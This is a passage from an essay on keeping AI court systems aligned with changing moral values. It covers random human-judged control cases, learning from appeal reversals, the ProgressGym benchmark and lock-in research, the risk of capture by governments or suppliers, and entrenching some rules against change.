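Appeals to a human judge can reveal an outdated rule much earlier, but this helps only if the judge can change the rule as well as the result. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept using a method that tribunal members had repeatedly rejected. A better design would make the system stop applying a rule as soon as an appeal court rejects it, and reopen earlier rulings that depended on it. This still relies on people to appeal. A tenant who has just lost her home may lack the money or energy, and if she thinks the machine applied the law correctly, she may not realise she could challenge the law itself.

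The court can avoid relying on appeals by reserving a random share of cases for judges who never see the system's draft. Suppose the system evicts tenants in 60% of cases and the judges evict them in 50% of 1,000 reserved cases. A sample of that size is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. With only 100 reserved cases, the margin would be about 10 points and the court couldn't be sure. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on matching AI systems to human values, concludes that such systems need regular monitoring throughout their lifetimes.

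Reserved cases would also keep judges in practice and provide training data that the system hasn't influenced, so its values would lag less. Many courts already assign judges at random, and a litigant's prospects can depend heavily on which judge they get. This weakens the complaint some litigants would make that a lottery decided whether they got a human judge. The sample has to be random to reveal a gradual change. If judges receive only the hard cases, they can develop the law there, but nobody will notice when the system's routine rulings become unjust.

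Finally, the system could be uncertain about its own objective and treat human corrections as evidence about it. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to the view that public disgust should not count, and judges are three times as likely to reverse its rulings if that view is right as if it is wrong. After five independent reversals, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%. But if the designers had given the view a probability of zero, it would stay at zero however many rulings the judges reversed. Designers who want the system to learn therefore have to give some probability even to moral views that seem absurd. The system can't assign a probability to an idea that nobody has thought of yet, and it will learn from judges' mistakes as readily as from their insights.

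### ProgressGym

All these designs react to changes that people have already made. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted AI systems to learn how moral views change, so that they could keep up with progress or even anticipate it. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 language model on that century's text. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the thirteenth-century model called God the ultimate ruler, to whom the king was accountable, while the twenty-first-century model answered that the relation depends on the culture.

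These models stand in for the people of each century. Qiu and colleagues measured each model's values with about 5,100 questions on moral dilemmas and world views, and condensed the answers into a list of 19 numbers. They compared two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions. An AI system then faces three challenges:

- In Follow, it has to match each century's values as they change.
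- In Predict, it sees only the values up to the present century, and scores more for being close to later ones.
- In Coevolve, it also influences the people. The researchers train the model that represents them on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers, and score how close that model gets to the values of later centuries.

Of the two kinds of method tested, the simpler trains the AI on the current century's preferences. The other extends the trend in preferences into the future and trains the AI on the result. Suppose people preferred answer A in one century (scored −1) and answer B in the next (scored +1). A straight line through these points reaches +3 a century later, so the AI learns to prefer B three times as strongly as it would from the current century alone. If people preferred B in both centuries, the line stays at +1. A more complicated version fits a curve to three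 centuries and extends it two centuries ahead.

The table shows the results when the AI built on its training from earlier centuries and learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a technique called direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
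| Straight-line trend | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved trend | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extending the trend scored slightly lower than following current preferences on Predict, the task it was meant for. The curve scored highest on Coevolve, but following current preferences scored almost as high there (38.65) with RLHF, a different technique that first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences. With RLHF, extending the trend beat following current preferences on Predict, 29.49 to 23.25. However, repeated RLHF sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, and the curve's advantage may come mostly from avoiding such breakdowns. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

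The scores are also hard to interpret. The models' answers to basic moral questions were very similar across the centuries, so a system whose values never changed might have scored well too. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models captured historical values only to a limited extent. That isn't surprising, because Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text before they trained it on historical documents. Nearly all of those documents are in English, so the measured trend is mostly that of English-speaking writers.

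A more basic problem is that the scoring treats later values as better. This equates progress with change, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as neutral about the direction of progress. The laws that segregated the American South came after a period in which Black men there had voted and held office, and a system that extended the trend of the 1890s would have predicted more segregation. A trend also can't contain an idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues also suggest using AI to reason about moral philosophy, which is closer to what Bentham did when he examined the supposed harms of sex between men one by one.

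### Research since ProgressGym

Later work has concentrated more on how values get stuck. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each try to estimate an unknown quantity and consult the same AI. The AI learns from their opinions and reports back a combined view. People treat this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so everyone becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. If *n* people consult the AI, *a* is how much it trusts each of them and *b* is how much each of them trusts it, the group settles on a false answer whenever

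*n* × *a* × *b* > 1.

With 100 judges and both kinds of trust at 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the court locks in an error. If 40 of those judges worked without the system, it would learn from all 100 but influence only 60. The product would fall to 60 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.86, and the group would reach the truth in the long run. This is another reason to have some judges work without the system's drafts. But the model applies to questions with a true answer that people can observe for themselves, however imperfectly, and it is controversial whether moral questions are like that.

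Qiu and colleagues also looked for this effect in real conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped and stayed lower after some new versions came out, though in other cases it grew. This range is only distantly related to users' moral views, so the result is weak evidence about morality.

Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to institutions that follow public opinion. If assistants slow changes in public opinion, the institutions change more slowly too, which the researchers call "double stagnation". They also find that when developers give every assistant the same values, groups with different ways of life become more alike, even if they have little contact with each other. A single national adjudicator could likewise make a country's regions more alike.

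Models such as Talkie avoid ProgressGym's problem of modern knowledge because they are trained without modern text. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 participants to predict the moral judgments of either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Those who predicted Talkie's judgments became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. A judge who read such a model's judgment of a case might similarly notice which old assumptions survive in present law. A series of these models, each trained on text up to a different date, would also make a much better version of ProgressGym possible.

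### Capture and change for the worse

Whoever updates the AI judges can control how the court decides cases. Replacing every AI judge every three years would let most governments choose the entire bench during a single term. Countries often give judges long terms partly to prevent this. Members of Germany's Constitutional Court serve for 12 years and can't be reappointed, and in 2024 parliament wrote the length of the term into the constitution so that a later simple majority couldn't change it. A private supplier could also change a court's values, perhaps without anyone noticing. Crootof warns that companies already make many such choices for profit.

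A court could use three systems that decide by majority and replace one each year, so that no government could choose a majority in its first year. Before switching to a new version, the court could also run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases and publish every case in which the ruling changed. If 300 rulings changed and 280 of those changes went against tenants, people could ask why.

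Even honest updates can make the law worse if public norms get worse. On 28 June 1935, the Nazi government greatly widened the German law against sex between men. The same statute required judges to punish acts that no law covered if they deserved punishment according to the basic idea of a criminal law and "healthy popular feeling". In effect, this required judges to follow current norms as the regime defined them, and a court system that updated overnight would have complied everywhere at once.

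The Allies removed that instruction after the war, but West Germany kept the wider law against sex between men until 1969, and the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1957. About 50,000 men were convicted under it in those years. A rule about the speed of change affects good and bad changes alike, since fast updating would have helped the Nazis introduce the law and slow updating helped keep it in force after they lost power. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that their model, which rewards people for fitting their social environment, contains no ethical claims, and that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty.

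### Entrenchment as protection

People sometimes have good reason to make a rule hard to change. Crootof compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Nations also bind themselves, with constitutions and treaties. Cox mentions that an algorithm could serve as a "pre-commitment device" for judges in the same way. If the ban on convicting the innocent were part of a court's software and took a two-thirds vote of parliament to remove, a frightened public or an ambitious minister would find it harder to get around.

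The German constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, on which the ruling about hijacked aircraft partly relied. Other laws make change easier in one direction than the other. A British act of 2022, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animal welfare, covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation, but removing an animal would take a new act of Parliament. An AI adjudicator could likewise have a simple procedure for recognising new holders of rights and a difficult one for excluding existing ones.

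This works less well for the list of rights itself, because a right given to one person can oppress another. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states, and only the Civil War kept the proposal from going further. Its supporters thought they were protecting rights of property and self-government. Crootof points out that even an elected legislature favours itself over future voters when it locks in a rule.

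A court could make the parts of a system harder to change where mistakes would be harder to undo. Changing the limits on executions and on convicting the innocent could require a constitutional amendment. Weights, such as how many needless jailings a bail system accepts to prevent one serious crime, could expire every few years unless the legislature voted to renew them. Judges could revise definitions, such as what counts as reasonable care, whenever a case exposed a problem. Someone would still have to decide which rules deserve the strongest protection, and they could protect a bad rule, as many people in England in 1785 would have done with the ban on sodomy.
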